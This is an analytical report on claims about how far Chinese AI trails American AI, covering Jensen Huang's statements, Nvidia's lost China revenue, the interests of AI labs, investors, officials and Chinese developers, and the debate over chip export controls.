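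Huang made most of this case on 3 December 2025 at CSIS, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). On the second step, he said people had expected China's AI industry to suffer without American chips, and that this "has not happened". On the third, he said China's chip industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20% to 30%, so China would soon catch up.

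How soon China would draw level depends on where it starts. If its chip industry were a tenth the size of the rest of the world's and doubled each year while the rest grew by 25%, the ratio between them would rise by a factor of 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 each year, and China would catch up in about five years. Few industries keep doubling for that long, and equal sales would not mean equally good chips. In the same conversation, Huang said American chips were several generations ahead.

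Huang also worries about software. Developers have written programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, since 2007, and customers who rely on those programs are reluctant to switch. Huang expects that if Chinese developers have to build on Chinese chips, China will export both those chips and the software for them. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei grew large at home and then sold its equipment abroad.

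The investor Brad Gerstner had described the financial side of the third step to Huang that September on the BG2 podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). He said that forcing Nvidia out had given Huawei monopoly profits in China, which were paying for a three-year plan to overtake Nvidia.

Each inference has a gap. China's closeness does not show how close it would be if it could buy any chip it wanted. As for the third step, China was also keeping Nvidia out by December 2025, and Huang joked that Nvidia was the first company in history that both sides had banned. Lifting the American controls alone would not have restored Nvidia's sales.

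The last step in Huang's argument is the most doubtful, because a small gap can also be a reason to keep the controls. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told DeepSeek's investors that computing resources explained every difference between Chinese and American AI. If he was right, selling China more chips could remove what remains of the American lead. Huang's conclusion therefore holds only if keeping Chinese developers on American technology is worth that risk. Near parity alone doesn't show that it is, though his point about software is an argument for it.

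### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export controls, so its H20 sales show directly what the rules cost the company. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the chip to China. Nvidia (2025) reported the effect on its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | $44.1 billion |
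| H20 sales before the license rule | $4.6 billion |
| H20 shipments it could not make | $2.5 billion |
| Charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion |
| H20 sales it expected to lose in the next quarter | $8 billion |

The figure for missed shipments comes from The Decoder, and the $8 billion figure comes from Fortune (2025), which also reported that Nvidia had first expected a $5.5 billion charge.

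The H20 brought in about 10% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, even though the license rule came before the quarter ended. With the missed shipments, the share would have been about 15%. China's total share was higher because Nvidia also sells other products there, such as gaming chips. The charge lowered Nvidia's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, from 71.3% to 61%.

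In August, the Trump administration announced a plan to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that Nvidia had sold no H20 chips to China in its second quarter. The company left the chip out of its forecast but said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if the political problems were resolved.

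Nvidia's November 2025 outlook assumed no data-center computing revenue from China, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. A year later, its forecast of $130 billion for the coming quarter assumed the same, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Nvidia has still grown very fast, with revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Quarterly sales of $8 billion to China would have added only about 6% to its $130 billion forecast. But that is $32 billion a year, and investors who rely on Nvidia's forecasts are not counting on any of it. Huang told Gerstner that Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market, and that anyone who thought the market unimportant had their "head deep in the sand".

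### Huang's statements and the sales decisions

Huang's best-known remarks on China came while governments were deciding what Nvidia could sell there.

| Date | What Huang said | Chip sales at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2025 | China's AI would advance even without Nvidia | Nvidia was trying to resume H20 sales |
| 26 September 2025 | China is "nanoseconds behind us" | Washington would allow the H20 for a 15% cut, but China was resisting purchases |
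| 5 November 2025 | "China is going to win the AI race" | Washington had just confirmed a ban on selling Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line |
| Later that day | China is "nanoseconds behind America in AI" | The same |
| 3 December 2025 | American models are about six months ahead and chips are generations ahead | President Trump was days from allowing sales of the H200 |

The September remark is dated by its transcript. The July remark comes from Geopolitechs' (2025) translation of an interview with China's state broadcaster. Huang also said he wanted to continue serving the Chinese market. Saying that customers could manage without his product was at odds with selling it to them, but it supported his case in Washington, where he needed officials to believe that withholding chips achieved little.

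It is less clear than headlines suggested whether Huang's "nanoseconds" remark in September was about chips or AI in general. He said he had heard that China could never build AI chips, could not manufacture and was two or three years behind. He answered the last claim with "Come on. They're nanoseconds behind us." Since the first two claims concerned chips and factories, the third may have as well. PC Gamer reported that he meant AI technology and chipmaking, while Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* applied the remark to Chinese AI in general. In a November statement, he used the phrase about AI. If he meant chips in September, he contradicted himself in December, when he said American chips were generations ahead.

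Huang made the strongest claim, telling the Financial Times that China would win. His reasons had little to do with the quality of Chinese models. ChannelNews' *Nvidia Boss Claims China Will Win AI Race* lists lower energy costs, government subsidies and looser regulation. In *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), Axios reports that he complained about new AI rules American states were considering, and interprets his warning as a sign of frustration with calls for regulation. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) adds export restrictions to his reasons. Nvidia would benefit from a change in any of these American policies, since its customers need electricity and permission to build as well as chips.

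Hours later, Nvidia released a softer statement from Huang, which Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* described as walking the comment back. In it, Huang said that China was only nanoseconds behind and that it was "vital that America wins by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race* reported. The statement turned a forecast of American defeat into a warning, which was more useful to Nvidia because officials have little reason to change their policy if America has already lost the race.

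At CSIS a month later, Huang called the original report "a very good headline" that had left out the disclaimer. He then compared the two countries on five layers of the AI industry:

| Layer | Huang's comparison |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the United States |
| Chips | The United States is generations ahead |
| Infrastructure | China builds much faster; an American data center takes about three years |
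| Models | The best American models are about six months ahead, but China is well ahead in open models |
| Applications | About 80% of Chinese people expect AI to do more good than harm; in the United States it is the reverse |

On this account, a single statement about who is winning leaves out most of what matters. He gave the public opinion percentages from memory, as a rough illustration.

The general direction of these remarks matched Nvidia's interest. In all of them, Huang described China as strong enough that the United States would harm itself by leaving its market. But Nvidia wanted to sell there throughout the period, so the timing of the remarks cannot show whether he would have spoken differently without that interest.

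Changes in the strength of his claims are a better test. He gave his most measured account at CSIS in early December, just before the decision on the H200, saying that America led in both models and chips. If he simply exaggerated whenever a decision was near, he should have made his boldest claim then. Soon after the Blackwell ban, he predicted that China would win, which fits the suspicion, but he softened the prediction the same day, although Nvidia's interest had not changed. He may also have been more careful at CSIS because many in the audience knew the subject. Five remarks are too few to separate these explanations.

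### His claims and the measured gap

In December, Huang estimated that Chinese models were "probably, call it, six months" behind American ones. This was close to the average lag of seven months since 2023 that Epoch AI had found. He was also right that China led in open models. His account of chips agrees with that of practitioners in Shanghai, who said the following July that Huawei's processors were roughly two generations behind.

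"Nanoseconds" was a figure of speech, and as an estimate for models it was wrong, because the gap had never been less than four months by Epoch's measure. But Huang was responding to people who said China was two or three years behind, and zero is closer to seven months than two years is. A listener cannot infer a gap of six months from "nanoseconds", though, and the phrase spread much more widely than his later comparison of the five layers.

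It is too early to judge his forecast that China will win. A year later, American companies had the strongest public models, but the best Chinese model was only about three months behind on one index. The gap had narrowed, as he had warned, though this is weak evidence of which country will eventually lead.

On the podcast, Gerstner raised the obvious objection that Huang just wants to sell more chips. Huang replied that wanting American industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong". He is right about that, because a claim can be true whatever the speaker stands to gain. Huang also has unusual knowledge of China, where Nvidia has done business for 30 years.

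But his interest does affect how much a listener can learn from his saying it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that China is close behind. Suppose also that Huang would say it was close 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, hearing him say so should raise the listener's estimate to

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 54%.

If an expert with nothing to gain would make the claim only 20% of the time when it was false, hearing it from that expert would raise the estimated probability that it is true to about 83%. These percentages are invented, but they show why Huang's reply defends his honesty better than it supports his conclusion. His December estimate of a six-month lead deserves more weight than his remark about nanoseconds, because supporters of the controls could quote the estimate against him.

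### Cheap parity and the demand for chips

Claims that China has caught up at low cost can hurt Nvidia, as they did in January 2025. Critics of the export controls can cite these claims as proof that the controls don't work, but investors can take them to mean lower demand for chips.

Nvidia gains most if people believe both that China is close and that AI will need far more computing. Huang argues for both. In the September podcast, he said he was more confident than a year earlier that the computing used to run models would grow a billionfold. At CSIS, he said demand was rising by a factor of 10,000 or even a million each year. He offered these numbers loosely, probably to mean that demand will grow faster than any gain in efficiency.

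The two beliefs are hard to reconcile. If better models need enormous amounts of computing, cutting off a country's supply of the best chips should slow it down. But if China has kept up without those chips, other developers may also be able to manage with fewer.

One way to reconcile them is that Chinese developers are getting their computing power elsewhere. They could use Huawei's chips, as Huang predicts they will, or Nvidia chips they bought before the rules tightened, or they could rent or smuggle chips. The practitioners in Shanghai said developers already relied mostly on foreign hardware for their largest models. To the extent that this explains China's progress, it is at least as good a reason to close the gaps in the controls as to abandon the controls.

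### Lobbying and the dispute with Anthropic

Huang has made much of the case to officials himself. He told Gerstner that it had once been almost impossible to get appointments in Washington, but that President Trump was willing to meet business leaders. At CSIS he said he came to Washington to explain how policies that seemed to achieve their aims could have dire consequences for the United States.

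In 2025 Nvidia also lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia said that it already served American customers properly and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defense bill.

However, Huang accepted the principle behind the bill. At CSIS he said American companies should have "the benefit of the best and first". In December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). So Nvidia and the bill's supporters disagreed about whether the law should require this or leave it to the company.

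Anthropic has been the most prominent AI company arguing against the chipmakers. In April 2025 it called for strong export controls and better enforcement. It described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bellies and shipping them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as tall tales and said American companies should concentrate on innovation. In June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

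Anthropic and Nvidia also do business with each other. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* lists a $30 billion computing agreement that Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in November 2025. Anthropic needed Nvidia as a supplier while the two companies disagreed about China, and neither seems to have changed its position because of the agreement.

Their dispute over smuggling is easier to judge than the one over policy. At CSIS, Huang made light of smuggling, saying that a data-center GPU weighs two tons and costs $3 million, and that he would "love to see" someone smuggle one. He was describing a full rack of connected chips. A single chip is small enough to carry, and Nvidia also sells servers with only a few chips.

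By December 2026, Huang took chip smuggling more seriously. In his Senate statement, he said that smuggling is too complex for any company to stop alone and that Nvidia has developed technology to help detect it. Congress was then investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. It was also examining Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who US officials believe is a Chinese spy. Huang denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

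Huang had resigned in November over the affair, but Nvidia soon reinstated him after what ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) called an unusual push from Trump. According to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026), Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do". The episode suggests that Nvidia's influence in Washington depended heavily on Huang's relationship with Trump.

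At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The investigation may show whether Nvidia obeyed the export rules and whether Huang used good judgment, but it has little bearing on his estimates of the gap, which others can check against published scores.

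The political setting had changed since Huang's remarks in 2025. Mollenkamp (2026) reported growing demands in Congress for tighter rules in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. MLex noted in *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* that Democrats, who were already investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers, would control both houses from January. In his statement to the Senate, Huang said that "America must win the global AI competition" and gave three principles for American leadership in AI. None of them included an estimate of how far behind China was.

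## What AI companies, officials and Chinese developers gain from each account

Nvidia wanted American officials to believe that China was close behind so that they would let the company sell chips there. Others have used the same belief for different purposes. In July 2026, within a day of its release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, the work of building what a website's visitors see. According to the technology news site TNW, David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, blamed American regulation, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. A Wall Street investment chief called the result bad news for American companies that keep their models closed.

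### OpenAI's requests after DeepSeek's R1

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that DeepSeek had shown that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI asked for relief from state laws on the security of frontier models, because states could enforce those laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It wanted a clear right to train on copyrighted material, because Chinese developers would probably use it anyway. It also asked for policies to speed up data center construction and for wider government use of AI.

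All of these policies would have helped OpenAI whether or not China was close. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta both cited DeepSeek in support of policies they had lobbied for before it was widely known. DeepSeek's success can't have been their original reason for wanting those policies, though it may have given them another good one.

In the same document, Lehane described R1's reasoning as "at best on par with several US models". That description fits a narrowing lead, and it also suited OpenAI, which needed to worry officials about DeepSeek without encouraging customers to switch to it.

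OpenAI also proposed limits on Chinese models. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) called the filing protectionist and said that OpenAI wanted to ban Chinese models in every country in the top tier of the US export rules. Lehane's wording was narrower, suggesting that security requirements for data centers in those countries could include a ban on Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks. OpenAI would still gain from such a ban because it competes with DeepSeek.

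### Why closed-model developers need a wide lead

OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and both charge much more than their Chinese competitors. Investors therefore have to judge how many customers will keep paying their higher prices. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one AI investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and that the other 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic.

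That could still be a good business. If the closed models cost ten times as much per query, 5% of queries would bring in about a third of all spending. But customers will pay that much more only if they can see that the closed models are better at the hardest work.

Developers can protect a lead by keeping their best models private. Semafor described a future in which American developers stop releasing their strongest models and use them to build their own software businesses. This would also prevent Chinese companies from distilling the models.

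In a statement published on 27 July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but that China could not build more powerful models without American chips. His case for chip controls and action against distillation is stronger if China is close, and Anthropic's investors have less reason for alarm if China cannot overtake. But Amodei was writing about national security and had argued for the same measures long before K3, so there is little reason to think he described China this way for investors.

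### Sacks's charge against the closed labs

On 19 July 2026, three days after K3's release, Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quoted the post and a source close to the administration, who said that leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. At that rate, they would have done so three to six times in the year and a half between R1 and K3.

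Axios did not name the source, the labs or their allies, and gave no details of any proposal from them. An ally could be an investor or a think tank acting on its own. Someone close to the administration could also have shared Sacks's view of the labs. The account is decent evidence that people kept suggesting bans, but weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a more specific report from The New York Times that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

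OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly denied wanting a ban. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others supported an open letter defending open-weight models, which OpenAI later signed but Anthropic did not. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that barring American businesses from using them "would protect US AI companies from competition", which he said had never been his goal.

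These denials and the reports of lobbying could both be true, because a company can oppose a ban on all open-weight models and still seek narrower restrictions. Amodei publicly supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A Chinese model that failed such a test might have to leave the American market, which would benefit Anthropic. One reason he gave for testing is that a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, a concern that applies regardless of who benefits.

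A post by Dean Ball, OpenAI's new head of strategy, made the company's position less clear. According to Business Insider, Ball guessed that the Trump administration would eventually realize that its best strategy was to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* treated this as a proposal and quoted Sacks as saying that "weaponizing regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool" should be unacceptable. Ball had phrased it as a prediction, though calling something the administration's best strategy comes close to recommending it. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* defends Ball by saying that he made the same kind of comment before he joined OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's interests are a poor explanation for his opinion.

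### The interests of open models' defenders

The labs' critics also stood to gain. Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark, quoted in Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026), wrote that nearly everyone in the AI economy except OpenAI and Anthropic "has a reason to prefer an open foundation". Gurley was criticizing the two companies, but his claim also implies that nearly everyone who defends open models has a financial reason to do so.

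Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, uses other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the industry would welcome. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. These companies gain when Chinese models look good enough to use at a given price, even if they don't match frontier models.

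Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have signed the letter because it worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. In June, the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, and OpenAI then had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Banning Kimi K3 would make it easier for the government to ban American models too. OpenAI would therefore gain from fewer Chinese competitors but lose from the precedent, which may be why its statements are so hard to reconcile.

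### A paid campaign about Chinese AI

Wired reported in May 2026 that a nonprofit was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relays the report, names the nonprofit as Build American AI and says it has links to a political fundraising organization that major figures in the American technology industry support. The campaign reportedly encouraged influencers to discuss how Chinese progress could threaten Americans' jobs, data privacy and national security.

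These warnings could all be true even if China has not caught up. For example, a Chinese app with a model two years behind could still mishandle Americans' data. IBTimes UK reports Wired's findings as allegations, without confirming them independently. If they are right, some of the apparent public alarm about Chinese AI came from people paid by the industry's supporters, and officials should be careful about treating it as spontaneous.

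### American officials and supporters of export controls

Sacks used K3's near parity to argue against regulation. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he called K3's results "concerning" and said Americans were hindering themselves with bans on data centers and a push for the government to approve models before release. He had recommended light regulation for years. But he also told Axios that he believed the United States would win if it stuck with Trump's approach, and that prediction let him credit policies he had helped to make.

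By contrast, administration officials who worried about national security saw K3 as a reason to restrict Chinese models. They and Sacks agreed that China was close, so a better measurement of the gap would not have settled their dispute.

Supporters of export controls can make their case whether China is far behind or close. If China is far behind, they can say the controls are working. They can cite the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which found no evidence in V4 that Chinese companies were closing the gap and put it at roughly seven months and possibly growing. If China is close, supporters can say the remaining lead is too small to risk. After K3, a speaker in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* argued that the best way to stop Chinese companies from benefiting from distillation was to cut off their access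 to American computing power.

Supporters may have a good reason to recommend the same policy whatever the gap, because the gap alone cannot show how close China would be without the controls. The same limit applies to Huang's case against them. Opponents can also keep their position whatever the gap, by calling the controls useless if China is close and unnecessary if it is far behind.

### DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag

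Chinese developers have reasons to exaggerate their progress and reasons to play it down. Customers and investors prefer a developer that looks close to the frontier, but American officials are more likely to punish one. In 2025, Axios reported, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively barred Americans from accessing their models without a license.

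DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In a paragraph on reasoning tests, the company said that the model trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek found that V4 did better on these tests than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then about four months old, and marginally worse than GPT-5.4, then about two months old. On these results, DeepSeek could have claimed a somewhat smaller gap.

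Commentators, including the Council on Foreign Relations, soon applied the estimate to the whole model. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* did too, but added that the lag "feels further". They dropped the qualifications from DeepSeek's admission that it was behind, as reporters had done with its claim of parity in January 2025. CAISI's later estimate of about eight months suggests that ChinaTalk was right about V4 as a whole, and that DeepSeek's figure, though it seemed modest, was still favorable to the company.

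DeepSeek had a good reason not to say that its new model was months behind. Three days after the launch, the consultancy Trivium China (2026) wrote that the company was reportedly seeking outside funding for the first time, to keep its staff and buy more computing power. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026). Telling investors about the lag did not help it sell shares, which makes the statement more credible. However, fear of sanctions could have led DeepSeek to understate its model's abilities, and a lag it could blame on a chip shortage gave investors a reason to supply more money.

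### Moonshot's share offering

Moonshot had billions of dollars at stake while people argued about how good K3 was. Within a week of K3's launch, the press reported that the company planned to list its shares in Hong Kong in as little as six months. TNW's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* says K3 sped up the plan. By September, Moonshot had filed confidentially and hoped to raise $3 billion, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Sacra's investor profile, *Moonshot AI*, puts the company's valuation at $35 billion in July and about $50 billion in October.

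Moonshot's valuation may have risen more because of sales than because of claims of parity. TNW reports annualized revenue of $300 million in June, and Sacra's figures imply about $1 billion in August. Investors valued the company at well over 100 times its latest revenue in July but only about 50 times in October. Customers may have come because they believed K3 was close to the frontier, but they could also test it themselves, so they were harder to mislead than people who only read headlines.

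Moonshot did not claim that K3 was the best model overall. However, *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* notes that Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than the American models use on similar tests. The paper puts K3 at least four months behind, and most likely six.

Appearing close to the frontier could also cause Moonshot trouble in China. Gordon explains that a Chinese company needs approval from China's securities regulator to list in Hong Kong, and that companies working on strategic technologies may find it harder to get.

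### Chinese researchers' estimates

On 10 January 2026, leading Chinese researchers discussed the gap between Chinese and American AI at a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* presents a translation of the discussion. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Speakers cited a shortage of computing power and said American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger.

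Lin's estimate was about overtaking the American companies, not getting close to them. He would still be right if a Chinese developer stayed three months behind for five years, so K3's success in July did not refute him.

Tang Jie of Zhipu was also pessimistic, though his position is less clear. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* translates him as saying the gap "may not have narrowed". Other reports have him saying it may be widening, and the headline of Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) omits the "may".

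Zhipu had gone public in Hong Kong only days before, so Tang had an obvious reason to sound confident. He did not, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. Researchers who say they lack chips may also be hoping for help from their own government or looser American controls. Even so, these speakers were better placed than most commentators to know how the shortage was affecting them.

### Chinese state media

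Chinese state media used K3 to argue that American restrictions had failed. In the Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang (2026) quoted a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who said the restrictions had not stopped some Chinese models from showing their strengths. Zhang relied heavily on American sources, including Axios and the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called K3 "largely on a par with the best American models" and said it could severely damage OpenAI's and Anthropic's share offerings.

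Zhang's main numerical evidence was K3's score of 1,679 on Arena's front-end coding ranking, compared with 1,631 for Fable 5. If the usual formula for Arena's ratings applies, a 48-point difference means users would prefer K3's work in about 57% of comparisons. That is a real lead in one kind of coding, but it is little evidence of K3's other abilities.

Two other articles that month described American anxiety. Su (2026), in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, cited the open letter as a sign of a contradiction between American companies and their government. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) made a similar argument, as its headline shows. Both outlets could make this case using statements from American companies, which had helped Beijing's argument without intending to.

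### The interests compared

| Party | Gains if the gap looks small | Gains if the gap looks large | What it has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lighter rules, infrastructure, limits on Chinese models | Confidence from investors and customers | The lead is narrowing, but R1 was "at best on par" |
| Anthropic | Support for chip controls and action on distillation | Confidence from investors and customers | China can get within months but cannot overtake without US chips |
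| Nvidia | A case for selling chips to China | Little | China is close behind |
| Companies using or hosting open models | Cheap models and pressure on prices | Little | Keep open models available |
| David Sacks | A case against regulation | Credit for Trump's policies | K3 is "concerning", but the US can win |
| Supporters of export controls | A reason to tighten controls | Evidence that controls work | Both, after different models |
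| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Customers and investors | Less risk of sanctions | V4 trails by three to six months; K3 is competitive but not the best overall |
| Chinese state media | Evidence that US restrictions failed | A case for self-reliance | K3 exposes American anxiety |

As with Huang's remarks, these motives are reasons to check a claim but do not refute it. OpenAI gains when investors believe its lead is wide, and Moonshot gains when they believe it is narrow. If a motive alone refuted a claim, both companies would be wrong whatever the size of the gap. Even if Sacks is right that closed labs would profit from restrictions on open models, Amodei may also be right that some of those models are dangerous.

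## What near parity was taken to prove about chip export controls

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's record loss, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a commentary arguing that US chip controls might be speeding up China's progress in AI. The same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the controls had become more important. Both started from DeepSeek's success, but they could reach opposite conclusions because nobody can tell from a model's test scores how many chips its developer had, how it got them, or what it would have built with more.

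### Opposite conclusions from one event

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that Chinese engineers were learning to do more with limited computing power, while broad controls cost American companies sales and did little for American leadership. According to Kahn, Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, had written in the Financial Times a week earlier that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney said in the report carried by WFDD that the blockade had not succeeded so far.

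It is hard to argue both that the controls failed to restrict DeepSeek and that they made it efficient. They could have pushed DeepSeek to economize only by making chips scarce, which means they did limit its supply.

Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had used American-designed chips, which it had bought before the rules covered them or obtained in spite of the rules. They argued that DeepSeek's success showed the rules were late and easy to evade, and that they should be improved. The think tank RAND called for better controls in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, also responded to DeepSeek by suggesting stronger controls at his confirmation hearing, as McKay reported in *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*.

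Gregory Allen answered the claim about efficiency in March, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Every leading developer tries to use fewer chips per result to save money, and DeepSeek's parent company was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed. American developers can also copy the methods DeepSeek published and run them on far more chips. So even if the controls pushed DeepSeek to innovate, China did not keep all of the benefit.

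### Amodei's premises

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued from seven premises:

1. Models get steadily better as developers use more computing power to train them.
2. Better methods cut the cost of reaching a given ability by perhaps four times a year, and developers spend the savings on stronger models.
3. V3's low training cost was in line with that trend.
4. R1 appeared when training models to reason was so new that small budgets brought large gains, so for a while several companies could do it.
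5. DeepSeek had tens of thousands of advanced chips, so its success does not show that a developer can manage without them.
6. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
7. Only well-enforced controls can keep China from getting millions of chips.

He concluded that the controls would largely decide whether only the United States and its allies had such AI, at least for a time, or China had it too. He feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses.

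Amodei supported the third premise with arithmetic. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so under the trend alone, an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper by then. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse, so it should have been about eight times cheaper. Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 at $5.6 million was only about five times cheaper, less than the trend implied. The fourfold annual rate is Amodei's guess, and the factor of two is his judgment of a competitor's model. But with Epoch AI's lower estimate of threefold a year, which Allen uses, V3 should still have been about five or six times cheaper.

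The fifth premise is the most important for the argument about DeepSeek. Amodei relied on reports that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that the major American developers had two to three times as many. If so, DeepSeek is poor evidence that chips don't matter. But the same figures imply that the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back very much. Amodei accepted this, saying the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips.

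Amodei's predictions have had mixed results. He expected the gap in chips to grow greatly, and it seems to have done so. Liang reportedly told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the American leaders' computing resources, though the two figures are rough and may not measure the same thing. Amodei also expected that several companies would soon no longer be able to produce good reasoning models. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he counted one Chinese company near the frontier and said its future there depended on how many chips it could get. By late 2026 Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were also near the frontier, and Chinese models had not fallen further behind even though the gap in chips had apparently grown.

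The seventh premise leaves out that a Chinese company can get around the controls without smuggling, by renting chips in a data center abroad. Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

### The year when China could buy H800s

Allen attributes DeepSeek's success mainly to a mistake in the first controls. The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. American officials expected Chinese buyers to be left with the V100, a 2017 chip, because they thought Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China.

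They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips by blowing electrical fuses in them. Nvidia used this method to slow the A100's connections and sold the altered chip in China as the A800. It then released the H800, a slightly modified H100 that computes just as fast but exchanges data more slowly.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not block the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year ending that month, although this includes products that few customers used for AI. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s. Nvidia confirmed that the chips used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

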